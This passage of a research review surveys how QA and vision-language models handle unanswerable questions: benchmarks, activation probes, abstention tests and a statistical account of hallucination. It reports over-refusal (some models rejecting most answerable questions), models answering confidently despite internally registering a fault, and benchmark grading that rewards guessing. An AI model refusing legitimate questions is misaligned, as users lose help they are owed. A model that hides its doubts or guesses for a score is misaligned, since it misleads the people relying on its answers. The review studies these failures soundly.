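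The table gives F1 scores. For unanswerable questions, F1 is the percentage that the system declined to answer. The last two columns give the scores when the team first trained the model on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. Each pair is labeled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither.

| Test questions | SQuAD 2.0 only | MNLI with three labels first | MNLI with two labels first |
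| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD 2.0, all questions | 81.0 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| New material, answerable | 62.4 | 71.7 | 78.1 |
| New material, competitive | 20.8 | 46.4 | 26.0 |
| New material, non-competitive | 28.5 | 75.6 | 47.2 |

The system declined 78.4 percent of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, but it answered more than 70 percent of the new unanswerable questions, even when the sentence contained no candidate answer. Its score on unanswerable questions fell by at least 50 points. Unfamiliar material explains some of that drop, since the score on answerable questions fell too, by about 21 points.

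The rules for SQuAD 2.0 suggest a further explanation. Question writers had to make sure that the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer to each unanswerable question. This made the dataset harder, but it also excluded nearly all of the questions that are easiest to decline, those for which the paragraph contains nothing resembling an answer.

Training on MNLI first helped a great deal, although MNLI contains no questions. Its "neither" label marks pairs in which one sentence doesn't settle whether the other is true, which is close to judging that a passage doesn't answer a question. Merging "neither" with "implies" removed most of the benefit for unanswerable questions. The two-label version still had the highest score on SQuAD 2.0, but the margin was not statistically significant. Anyone choosing by ordinary held-out scores would have picked this version, which declined 47 percent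 of the non-competitive questions, over the three-label version, which declined 76 percent.

In a follow-up, *Yes, No or IDK*, Sulem, Hay and Roth (2022) found that training first on SQuAD 2.0 gave little or no help with unanswerable yes/no questions. This is weak evidence about transfer, because the baseline's accuracy (33.6 percent on one test and 52.0 percent on the other) was about the same as replying "I don't know" to everything would have scored.

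### Three sources of unanswerable questions about images

For images, the easiest way to get unanswerable questions is to pair pictures with questions at random. Ray, Christie and colleagues (2016), in *Question Relevance in VQA*, showed workers pictures with questions written for other pictures and asked whether each question applied. In 79 percent of the 10,793 pairs, it did not. The best detectors compared the question with a caption or question that another program had generated for the picture. They were right about 74 percent of the time, averaged over the questions that applied and those that did not.

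Pairing questions with pictures at random produces few near misses. In one such pair, a question about the colour of a fork was matched with a picture of a man playing baseball. A system can reject that pair by noticing that the topics differ, without checking whether the picture contains a fork.

Ray and colleagues also collected general-knowledge questions that aren't about pictures. A program given only the part of speech of each word separated them from questions about pictures with 92 percent accuracy. It even correctly classified "What color is Spock's blood?" as general knowledge. But the general-knowledge questions came from the internet and the others from paid workers, so the program could have relied on differences in style. *Question Relevance in Visual Question Answering* (2018), which reused these questions, lists their lack of variety as a key limitation.

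*The Promise of Premise* (Mahendru, Prabhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that extracts the premises of a question, such as the existence of a big dog and a red dog in "Is the big red dog old?". The program then searches for the most similar picture in which exactly one premise is false, such as one with a big white dog. For a question about a fork, it found a picture of a similar meal with chopsticks. Each question appears once with a suitable picture and once with an unsuitable one, so a model can't tell from the wording alone whether the question is answerable.

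This control limits the range of examples. About 93 percent of the 53,911 examples involve a missing object or scene element, and the objects come from a list of 80 classes. The rest involve a wrong attribute, such as colour. The researchers removed counting questions and questions about whether something exists, because these don't have clear premises. They also left out relations such as "man kicking ball", because they couldn't reliably find pictures that made them false. Every negative example has a false premise, so the set doesn't include cases where the premise is true but the evidence is hidden, as when a woman's feet are out of sight.

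VizWiz avoids such rules by using real questions. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) collected more than 31,000 pictures and spoken questions from the app's users. Of these questions, 28 percent are unanswerable, often for reasons that pairing would rarely produce, such as a poor photograph.

A collection drawn from real use also has gaps. This one reflects the needs of one app's users, and experts removed pictures that might reveal personal or embarrassing information. It contains none of the questions that sighted people ask about clear photographs. Poor pictures are also so common among the unanswerable cases that a system could learn to decline whenever a picture is blurred, even if the question can still be answered, such as what colour a shirt is.

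### Current vision-language models

Recent models can recognise many unanswerable questions but often don't do so unless asked whether the question can be answered. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tests models on unedited photographs in which the relevant detail is usually too small or hidden. Each model received the questions in two forms, one asking for a direct answer and the other asking whether a viewer could reliably answer. The table shows some of the newer models, including three of the smaller commercial ones.

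| Model | Unanswerable questions declined when answering directly | Unanswerable questions recognised when asked to judge | Answerable questions accepted when asked to judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has the best score in the middle column partly because it also rejected most of the answerable questions. *VisionTrap* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which the model LLaVA flagged 96.7 percent of unanswerable questions but also nearly all of the answerable ones.

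*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses 1,404 pairs of simulated videos. One video in each pair shows how an event turns out, and the other hides the outcome or stops before it, for instance while dice are still tumbling. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer 30 percent of the unanswerable cases under an ordinary prompt and 83 percent when told to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. With that instruction, it wrongly declined only 4.2 percent of the answerable cases.

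The average combines very different rates for different kinds of question. In the scenes with unpredictable outcomes, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 54.6 percent of questions that were faulty in themselves, such as one about a ball of a colour that doesn't exist, but only 6.5 percent of questions about videos that stopped too early. For GPT-5 Pro, the figures were 23.8 and 0.4 percent. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) found that, in videos with sound, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 86 to 99 percent of false premises about what was visible, depending on the type, but 28 to 60 percent of those about what was audible.

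Adding a checker can increase abstention but reduce accuracy on answerable questions. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) altered picture-based exam questions so that they no longer had a clear answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 1.2 percent of them under an ordinary prompt. When a second agent reviewed each answer, the system declined 82.9 percent, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.7 to 38.2 percent.

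### The regress of negative examples

Negative examples are inputs that a system should decline. The argument that adding them can't settle the matter has six steps:

1. A system that learns from examples when to decline needs negative examples, unless its builders supply the boundary as an assumption.
2. Somebody must obtain these examples by some procedure, such as pairing pictures at random, instructing writers or collecting an app's questions.
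3. Any practical procedure omits some kinds of unanswerable input, and it may leave marks on the examples it produces.
4. If the marks reliably separate negative examples from answerable ones, training rewards a system for detecting them just as it would for detecting that the answer is missing.
5. Held-out examples from the same procedure have the same omissions and marks, so a high score on them doesn't reveal which of the two the system learned.
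6. Builders can add examples from another procedure, but steps 2 to 5 apply to those as well.

He and Chen measured how common such marks are by training small classifiers to predict answerability from only half of the input. One part of the benchmark MM-UPD makes questions unanswerable by deleting the right option from a multiple-choice list. A classifier that saw the question and options but no picture was right 99.8 percent of the time. In another benchmark, TUBench, the builders made some questions unanswerable by blanking out cells in a table. A classifier that saw the table but not the question was right 99.7 percent of the time. A model trained on such data could therefore succeed without comparing question and picture, though these results don't show that any particular model uses the marks. *Dr. No* (2026) still uses MM-UPD to evaluate a method for making models abstain.

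Dataset builders can remove the cues they know give away the label. The same classifiers did no better than always choosing the more common label on most of UNK-VQA, a benchmark that alters pictures or questions in five ways. For their own dataset, He and Chen discarded questions whose wording gave away the label, and neither half of the input then predicted the label on its own.

Omissions are harder to remove because they follow from how the questions are generated. *MMOOC* (2026) generates one category of questions by instructing a model to ask about an object or attribute that the picture doesn't contain. A system could handle this whole category by checking each noun and adjective against the picture, but that check wouldn't lead it to decline a question about a sign too distant to read.

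He and Chen trained a detector on questions filtered to remove these marks, and on other material that included VizWiz photographs, but most of what it learned did not carry over to other datasets. It judged answerability correctly for 87.3 percent of held-out questions from their own dataset, but for only 54.2 percent on TUBench and 55.4 percent on UNK-VQA, where always choosing the more common label would have scored about 51 and 54 percent. He and Chen describe this as effective generalisation because the detector did better than the other methods they tried. With TUBench's own prompts the gain was larger, from 59.2 percent for the original model to 64.9 percent after training.

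The regress shows that a held-out test can't establish that a system trained on negative examples will succeed on new kinds of them. It doesn't prove that the system will fail. Steps 2 to 5 also apply to answerable examples, and systems often handle new kinds of those. But answerable questions all have evidence that supports an answer, whereas an input can lack an answer for many unrelated reasons. In the theorem on labelled errors, the labels eventually cover every error, which no finite collection can do.

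### How far varied examples transfer

The best reply to the regress is that builders don't need an example of every kind if the system learns something general from a varied sample. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich put this idea into practice in 2018 with outlier exposure. A classifier with K classes trains on its usual examples and on a large, varied collection of unrelated ones, the outliers. The loss is

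average of −log p(correct class) over usual examples + λ · average of −(1/K) · (log p_1 + … + log p_K) over outliers

The second term is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, 1/K, so training lowers its confidence on outliers, and the constant λ sets how strongly it does so. Detection generally improved even on kinds of outlier that the researchers had kept out of training, so the benefit isn't confined to the kinds used in training.

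Studies by Li and colleagues and by Lee and Kang found that training on outliers can reduce accuracy on familiar objects, and that most or all of the gain from fitting a detector to unfamiliar images can vanish on a new dataset. Outlier exposure also trains a system to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, which doesn't help when a question looks familiar but its answer is missing.

A detector can also transfer between kinds of unanswerable question. Pramono and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a vision-language model to tell answerable videos from unanswerable ones. When they trained it on one set of physical scenes and tested it on another, its AUROC reached 0.91 in the best case. That figure is somewhat inflated because they used the test labels to choose which layer of the model to read. The scenes also came from the same simulator and became unanswerable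 in similar ways. By contrast, the detector that did poorly on TUBench had to transfer from photographs to geometry problems, tables and computer code.

The MNLI result is the most encouraging because the added training was for a different task, yet it raised the share of non-competitive questions that the system declined from 28 to 76 percent. The training probably taught the system to check whether a text supports a claim. That check applies whatever the reason an answer is missing, so the system doesn't need to have seen every kind of unanswerable question. But the system still answered more than half of the competitive questions, so the check was far from reliable.

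Builders can measure transfer by leaving out one procedure for producing unanswerable examples at a time, as they might leave out one hospital's X-rays. For example, they could train on mismatched pictures and human-written questions, then test on VizWiz. This would expose a system that had learned only features peculiar to its training examples. But as with the hospitals, each procedure counts as only one observation, and the procedures researchers have thought of are not a random sample of the ways a question can lack an answer.

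## Whether large language models recognise unanswerable questions

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a corpus containing much of the text people have written, a stage called pretraining. This corpus omits far fewer topics than a collection of photographs or algebra problems. It also includes many discussions of why particular things can't be known, from proofs that an integral has no elementary formula to historians' remarks about lost records. But it may still contain few questions followed by a justified "this can't be answered". People rarely write down meaningless questions, and someone who can't answer a question on an internet forum usually doesn't reply.

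Developers could add the missing examples in the next stage, post-training, when they train the model on sample responses and feedback. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a version after each step of post-training. The early steps made the model better at declining most kinds of unanswerable question, but worse at declining questions whose context lacked a necessary detail. The team suggests that the post-training data may contain few prompts of that kind.

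A large language model can recognise unanswerable questions in three senses. Its internal activity may differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, it may judge correctly when asked whether a question has an answer, or it may decline an unanswerable question without being reminded that it can. Most users rely on the third, because someone who thinks to ask whether a question has an answer already suspects that it might not.

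### Finding answerability in a model's activations

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of one) in the text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a question has an answer.

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) measured how well three models detected unanswerable questions in three datasets that pair questions with passages. They used an F1 score, which here combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined with the share of its refusals that were justified. On Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches, the model Flan-UL2 scored 13.8 without a hint and 83.9 when the prompt explained what to reply if the passage had no answer. The hint also lowered the models' scores on answerable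 questions by about 8 percent on average.

Probes on the last layer, each trained on 800 questions, scored between 75.5 and 90.4 even without the hint. Probes on the model's initial representation of a token scored at most 48.4, so the information about answerability arose in later processing. The team then altered Flan-UL2's activations so that no linear probe could recover this information. After the change, the model's own score for declining SQuAD 2.0 questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, which suggests that its replies depended partly on the information.

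Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a signal that would carry over between datasets. Their method, difference-in-means, has four steps:

1. Run the model on 1,200 labelled questions, half of them unanswerable, and record the activations in every layer at several positions just after the question.
2. For each layer and position, compute v = (average activations for unanswerable questions) − (average activations for answerable ones). Each v is a candidate direction.
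3. Add each candidate to the model's activations on a separate set of questions, and keep the one that makes the first token of the word "unanswerable" most probable.
4. Score a new question by h · v / ‖v‖, where h is its activations at the chosen layer and position, and classify it as unanswerable if the score is above a cut-off.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (4, 5) for unanswerable questions and (1, 1) for answerable ones. Then v is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the two averages score 6.4 and 1.4. A new question with activations (3, 4) scores 5, so it would be classified as unanswerable if the cut-off were 3.9, halfway between the two scores.

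The table shows some results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The scores are F1 averaged over the answerable and unanswerable classes. RepLiQA uses documents that are not on the web, and MuSiQue has questions that require combining several facts.

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 83.6 | 73.4 | 75.3 | 53.8 |
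| Direction from SQuAD 2.0, original cut-off | 82.7 | 91.7 | 75.7 | 48.6 |
| Direction from SQuAD 2.0, new cut-off | 82.7 | 91.5 | 77.4 | 77.0 |
| Probe trained on MuSiQue | 44.3 | 50.2 | 51.9 | 83.0 |
| Direction from MuSiQue, original cut-off | 51.0 | 65.0 | 57.3 | 77.1 |
| Direction from MuSiQue, new cut-off | 82.5 | 90.8 | 77.0 | 77.1 |

With a suitable cut-off, the direction from MuSiQue works almost as well on SQuAD 2.0 as the direction from SQuAD 2.0 itself, which is good evidence that the model represents something common to both datasets. But Lavi and colleagues used labelled questions from the new dataset to choose each new cut-off, and people building a system don't have such labels for a region their corpus omits. With the original cut-off, the direction from MuSiQue scored only 51.0 on SQuAD 2.0.

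The directions also transferred less well to questions that are unanswerable for other reasons. On SelfAware, which includes philosophical questions and ones without scientific consensus, they scored between 71 and 79 with a new cut-off. On CREPE, a set of online forum questions with false assumptions, they scored between 59 and 62.

Adding a direction to the activations strongly enough made the models decline 97 percent of unanswerable questions, but also 95 percent of answerable ones. The intervention makes a model decline more often without improving its ability to tell the two kinds of question apart. Step 3 may contribute to this, because it selects the direction that most promotes the word "unanswerable".

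Another way to look for a general signal is to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to a recognisable concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched about 131,000 features of the model Gemma 2 for any that predicted answerability in SQuAD 2.0. The best feature was right about 80 percent of the time on that dataset, compared with about 90 percent for an ordinary probe.

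The features and the probe were then tested on other datasets. Both did well on equations with an undefined variable, such as finding n × t given only n = 17 and u = 38. On questions about the ages of famous and unknown actors, a few features did well but the probe did badly. The features did badly on yes/no questions about passages. Some other features did suit the new datasets, but the search on SQuAD 2.0 had not found them.

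The datasets may explain part of the difference between the two studies. All four of Lavi and colleagues' main datasets ask whether a passage contains a fact, while Heindrich and colleagues also used equations and general knowledge. Heindrich and colleagues kept the cut-offs from the original dataset, which can make a good signal look useless.

### Impossible problems that models still answer

The cotangent of −540° is undefined, and the Python expression `(1).startswith("1")` raises an error because numbers have no `startswith` method. Language models sometimes answer 0 to the first and "True" to the second. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied such failures in 11 models ranging from 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

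One study compared impossible problems in mathematics and programming with similar solvable ones. It used a version of difference-in-means that first removes the main ways in which solvable problems vary, and found a direction in each model's activations that separated the two kinds with an average AUROC of 0.94. The information needed to separate them was present before the model wrote its first word. The method was much worse at separating hard solvable problems from easy ones, with an AUROC of 0.61, so it wasn't mainly measuring difficulty.

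Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and in 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues traced those refusals to a single direction in the models' activations. Du and Hu measured the cosine of the angle between this direction and the one for impossible problems. It averaged 0.087, on a scale where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular. The angle was similar in models that had only been pretrained, so safety training had not created the separation.

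Du and Hu conclude that the models contain the information but don't reliably use it to produce a refusal. Their steering experiments support this. In Mistral-7B, adding the direction made the model object to valid problems, and subtracting it made the model answer impossible ones it had previously objected to. These changes were 33 to 44 percentage points more common than with a random direction. Results were more mixed in three other models, and adding the corresponding direction for SQuAD 2.0 questions changed behaviour by only 4 to 24 points.

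The low cosine is weaker evidence, because an impossible sum isn't harmful, so there is little reason for the two directions to match. A fairer comparison uses a direction computed from the models' own replies to impossible problems, contrasting replies that noted the fault with those that didn't. The average cosine in that comparison was about 0.4. The information is therefore partly connected to how the models respond, but not closely enough to prevent confident answers.

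### Asking whether a question has an answer

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) examines whether a model's confidence or its activations distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones that the model gets wrong. The table gives average scores for Gemma 2 2B on SelfAware, in units of each measure's standard deviation.

| Type of question | Confidence in the answer | Answerability score from the activations |
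| --- | --- | --- |
| Answerable, model right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, model wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence distinguishes the questions a model answers correctly, but is about the same for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones the model gets wrong. The activation score separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones, including those the model gets wrong. In principle, a system could use both measures to choose between "I don't know" and "this can't be answered".

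On SelfAware, however, much of the signal comes from wording. Probes on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, but a classifier based only on which words appeared in the question reached 0.87. CREPE is a stricter test because its sound and faulty questions both come from Reddit users asking for simple explanations. Wagner used 500 of each and tried several ways to detect the false premises.

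| Signal | AUROC across the five models |
| --- | --- |
| Confidence in the answer, with a trained classifier | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words in the question, without a language model | 0.59 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |
| Probe trained on CREPE | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference-in-means direction from CREPE | 0.74–0.78 |

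The activations still contain more information than the models' replies show, but far less than the SelfAware results suggested. An AUROC of 0.75 means that in a quarter of random pairs of one sound question and one with a false premise, the sound question scores as more likely to have the false premise.

Better prompts are of limited help, because a model told to point out false assumptions may also challenge sound questions. Llama 3.1 8B challenged none of the false premises when asked only to answer. With the instruction to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74 percent of them, but also 57 percent of the sound questions. It objected to one sound question, for instance, by saying that headlights aren't mandatory during the day. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76 percent of false premises and 78 percent of sound questions, so the instruction made it more critical but no more accurate.

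Wagner then used a probe to decide which questions should get the stricter instruction. Llama 3.1 challenged 42 percent of the false premises and 14 percent of the sound questions. With equal numbers of sound and faulty questions, the share of justified challenges rose from 56 to 75 percent, although Wagner describes this as roughly tripling their precision. A justified challenge can still contain a wrong correction. An automatic check confirmed correct challenges for only 47 percent of the false premises, even when Llama 3.1 had the stricter instruction for every question.

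### Declining in practice

If a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight, a good reply would ask for it. AbstentionBench tests whether models respond appropriately in such cases, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues counted a reply as abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem with the question. They used another language model to classify the replies, and its labels matched human labels 88 percent of the time on a sample.

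Results for models from 2024 and early 2025 varied widely. Some models declined nearly all the questions in a dataset of known unknowns but almost none in MediQ, a medical dataset. Model size made almost no difference on average, even between the 8 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Models that were more accurate on answerable questions were better at abstaining on some datasets and worse on others.

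The team compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the models their developers had built them from. The extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24 percent on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the team had made questions unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question. Allowing one model more reasoning steps raised its accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer.

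Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked more closely at how reasoning models fail on mathematics problems. Their main dataset contains competition problems made unanswerable by, for example, deleting information, making a condition unrealistic or removing the question. They prompted each model not to add assumptions and to write "I don't know" if the problem seemed unsolvable.

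Some models made up the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge in a problem about the price of an appliance. Others kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit. When a calculation contained an undefined operation ⊗, one model's reasoning repeatedly mentioned that information might be missing, then returned to guesses about what the operation could be.

The researchers also interrupted the models during their reasoning. In more than half of the runs that had ended at the token limit, the model could produce "I don't know" at some earlier point. When told that the problem was unanswerable and asked why, the models also often gave a correct reason, but this is weaker evidence of recognition because the request states that the problem is unanswerable. Probes provide evidence without that hint. By the end of the reasoning, most probes distinguished solvable from unsolvable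 problems with more than 80 percent accuracy, though they were trained on examples from the same dataset.

Liu and colleagues then built a system that monitors a model's activations during reasoning and encourages the model to abstain when the activations suggest that a problem may be unanswerable. The table gives percentages for the main dataset.

| Model | Unanswerable problems declined | With monitoring | Solvable problems answered correctly | With monitoring |
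| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 73.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 74.3 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 75.3 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

These models abstained much more often with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems, so they must have had usable information that was not affecting their outputs.

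### Why training may favour guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation for why models produce false answers. The explanation begins by relating generating statements to classifying them as valid or false.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. Suppose that the training corpus contains only valid statements. Any language model can serve as a classifier if we call a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. We test this classifier on a mixture, half drawn from the training distribution and half drawn evenly from the errors. The model's rate of generating errors then satisfies

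generation error ≥ 2 × (classification error) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to statements above the threshold. The proof is short:

- If the classifier wrongly accepts a share s of the errors, the model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates them with a total probability of at least s.
- If it wrongly rejects a share r of the training distribution, the model gives a total probability of at least r − δ to statements below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, and the rest goes to errors.
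- The classification error is (s + r)/2, so adding the two amounts gives the formula.

Pretraining tends to make the calibration error δ small. When δ is small and errors greatly outnumber valid statements, as wrong birthdays outnumber right ones, a model that can't distinguish the two must generate many errors.

This is compatible with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem that generating valid statements can be easier than recognising them. The bound from Kalai and colleagues applies to a model meant to reproduce the whole range of its corpus. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator can keep to a safe part of the valid statements, which would make δ large. Kalai and colleagues likewise point out that a model can avoid all errors by always replying "I don't know".

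They then consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. As with Good–Turing estimation, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else indicates how many facts are missing. If there are N training examples, this share is u, and each question has at least m wrong answers, then with 99 percent probability

generation error ≥ u − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, m is 364. If 20 percent of 100 million examples state a birthday that appears only once, the bound is about 18 percent minus δ.

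Post-training could teach a model to decline when it doesn't know the answer, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a model with a 10 percent chance of guessing a birthday correctly gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this kind of grading.

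Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. For a target of 90 percent, the penalty is nine points. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, develop the proposal and recommend adapting existing benchmarks in this way, since leaderboards seldom include separate hallucination tests.

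A benchmark affects a model only if developers train or choose models to do well on it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The Tülu experiment offers some support for the wider argument about incentives, because abstention got worse when the last step of post-training rewarded answers that a program could check.

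Several objections limit how much the theory explains. Daily AI News' *Paper close reading* gives the example of a chatbot that solves x² + 2x − 1 = 0 correctly until the last line, then writes 1 ± √2 instead of −1 ± √2. A penalty for guessing won't prevent this slip in reasoning if the model is confident in its answer. Kalai and colleagues allow for errors that come from a poor model rather than missing facts, but their proposed grading addresses only uncertainty.

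Defining an error is also difficult. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact was any statement that the source of the documents could produce. A true statement that never appears in Wikipedia would then be a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia. The 2025 paper avoids this by dividing statements into valid ones and errors, but it takes that division as given.

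The theory leaves a larger gap for unanswerable questions. It explains why a model guesses when it should reply "I don't know", but not why it misses a false premise. In the theorem about birthdays, every question has one correct answer, and the argument about grading assumes that some answer would earn a point. Penalties would help with false premises only if the model had low confidence in its answers to such questions, but Wagner found that confidence on CREPE was almost unrelated to whether the premise was sound.

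### Current scores and what the tests leave out

Recent comparisons of leading models often don't measure whether the models can recognise unanswerable questions. Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, gave about 1.51 confident wrong answers for every correct one, compared with 0.63 for Claude. This ratio doesn't show how often a model declines to answer. A model that answers all of 100 questions and gets 61 right has a ratio of 0.64, and so does one that gets 50 right, gets 32 wrong and declines 18.

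He and Chen's results for photographs are more informative because they separate judging a question unanswerable from declining to answer it. The newer models recognised most unanswerable questions when asked to judge them, but otherwise declined to answer few of them. Some 2026 models therefore still answer questions they can recognise as unanswerable, at least when the questions are about images.

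Even a broad test of abstention covers only part of the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues started from 82 existing datasets and grouped the ones they used into six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intentions. They state that the list isn't exhaustive, and it has no separate scenario for meaningless questions or for requests that break a formal rule, such as the cotangent of −540°. An average over these datasets also depends on which unanswerable questions researchers have chosen to collect. Because results range from almost zero to almost perfect, a different mix would give a different average.

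The way researchers create the questions can also leave clues about which ones are unanswerable. Deleting the context of a mathematics problem makes it shorter, so a detector could do well by measuring length. When Du and Hu matched answerable and unanswerable problems of this type by length, their method had an AUROC of 0.80, well below its average on their own problems. Labels can also be wrong. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 questions that their method had apparently misclassified and judged that 26 were mislabelled.

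Some correct labels also become wrong later. AbstentionBench labels a question about recent events as unanswerable if the answer has changed since the models' training data ended. A model that can search the web may find the new answer, and declining would then be a mistake.

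## What a claim of generalisation to all reasonable inputs can rest on

A test score describes particular examples, but people often read it as a statement about a whole task. Someone who argues that a program works on all reasonable inputs because it did well on a held-out test relies on four premises:

1. The program answered nearly all the held-out examples correctly.
2. The builders scored its answers against correct labels.
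3. The held-out examples are a random sample from the source of the corpus, and the builders fixed the program before testing it.
4. The program does as well on every kind of reasonable input as it does on inputs from that source.

Builders can check the first three premises by counting, auditing the labels and following the right procedure. The test provides no evidence for premise 4, because the score would be the same whether or not that premise was true. The error rate in a region the corpus omits could be anything from zero to 100 percent.

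Premise 4 can also fail when the corpus omits nothing. Suppose a program answers all 5,000 held-out examples correctly. If its true error rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)^5000, which is below 5 percent when r is above 0.06 percent. The builders can therefore rule out an error rate above about 1 in 1,700, at 95 percent confidence, but there may still be a small class of inputs on which the program always fails. Such a class may hardly matter in ordinary use, but someone who discovers it can choose to submit only inputs from that class.

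### Claims about a corpus, a region and every input

People use the word "works" for claims of very different strength. The table shows three such claims that someone might make about Lample and Charton's integration network.

| Claim | Example | What would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About the corpus distribution | "It solves about 98 percent of new problems from the backward generator." | A held-out test |
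| About a described region | "It integrates k · x⁴² for every whole number k from 1 to 100." | Tests throughout the region, or a reason why success on part of it carries over to the rest |
| About every reasonable input | "It gives a correct response to any elementary function." | A proof, or a checker that catches every wrong answer |

The claim about k · x⁴² is false, since the network fails on 88x⁴², but claims of this kind are useful. Anyone can tell whether a problem has this form without knowing its answer, so users know when the claim applies and critics know where to look for failures.

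A benchmark's name usually refers to an ability, such as reasoning, but its score covers only a set of questions, so it is easy to mistake a claim about the questions for a claim about the ability. In 2025 Olawale Salaudeen, Anka Reuel and colleagues argued that researchers should judge the validity of each claim drawn from a benchmark, since the same score can support one claim and not another. That year Andrew Bean and colleagues published a review in which 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 16 percent of the benchmark papers used statistical methods to compare models. The rest gave readers no way to check even the weakest of the three claims, that a difference between two models would persist on new questions from the same source.

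A whole field can overlook a biased benchmark for years. In 2014, researchers first trained a system to help choose variable orders for cylindrical algebraic decomposition, but according to Shafiq and colleagues, all work on this problem before 2023 overlooked the imbalance in the standard dataset.

Newer benchmarks try to keep the answers out of the training data. First Proof, a 2026 challenge, consists of ten research problems that its authors had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* notes that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review, so even premise 2 takes considerable work. With only ten problems, a model that solved them all could still have an error rate of up to 26 percent on similar problems, at 95 percent confidence. Because every problem has a solution, the challenge also can't show what a model does with a problem that has none.

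### How large a qualification a claim needs

In *Unanswerable Questions About Images and Texts*, Davis compares how much qualification three claims about AI systems need. Davis thinks the claim that chess programs always analyse a board better than people needs only a very small qualification. The claim that IBM's Watson, which beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011, answers the quiz show's questions better than people needs a significant one. The claim that Lample and Charton's network outperforms Mathematica needs a very large one, and Davis calls that claim more false than true.

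How much a claim of generalisation must be qualified depends on how often the accepted inputs that the system mishandles come up in use, not on how many of them exist. A chess program responds badly to nearly every possible board, but those boards don't come up in games. Watson probably falls in between, because quiz show writers make sure that every clue has an answer, while people elsewhere may ask questions that have none.

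A rough calculation shows how large the asterisk is for integration. On problems with elementary integrals, the network's first answer was right 98.4 percent of the time and Mathematica's 84 percent of the time, a lead of 14.4 points. Suppose that a share w of users' functions have no elementary integral, that the network returns a false formula for all of these, and that Mathematica correctly returns none. The network's overall lead is then

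14.4 · (1 − w) − 100 · w

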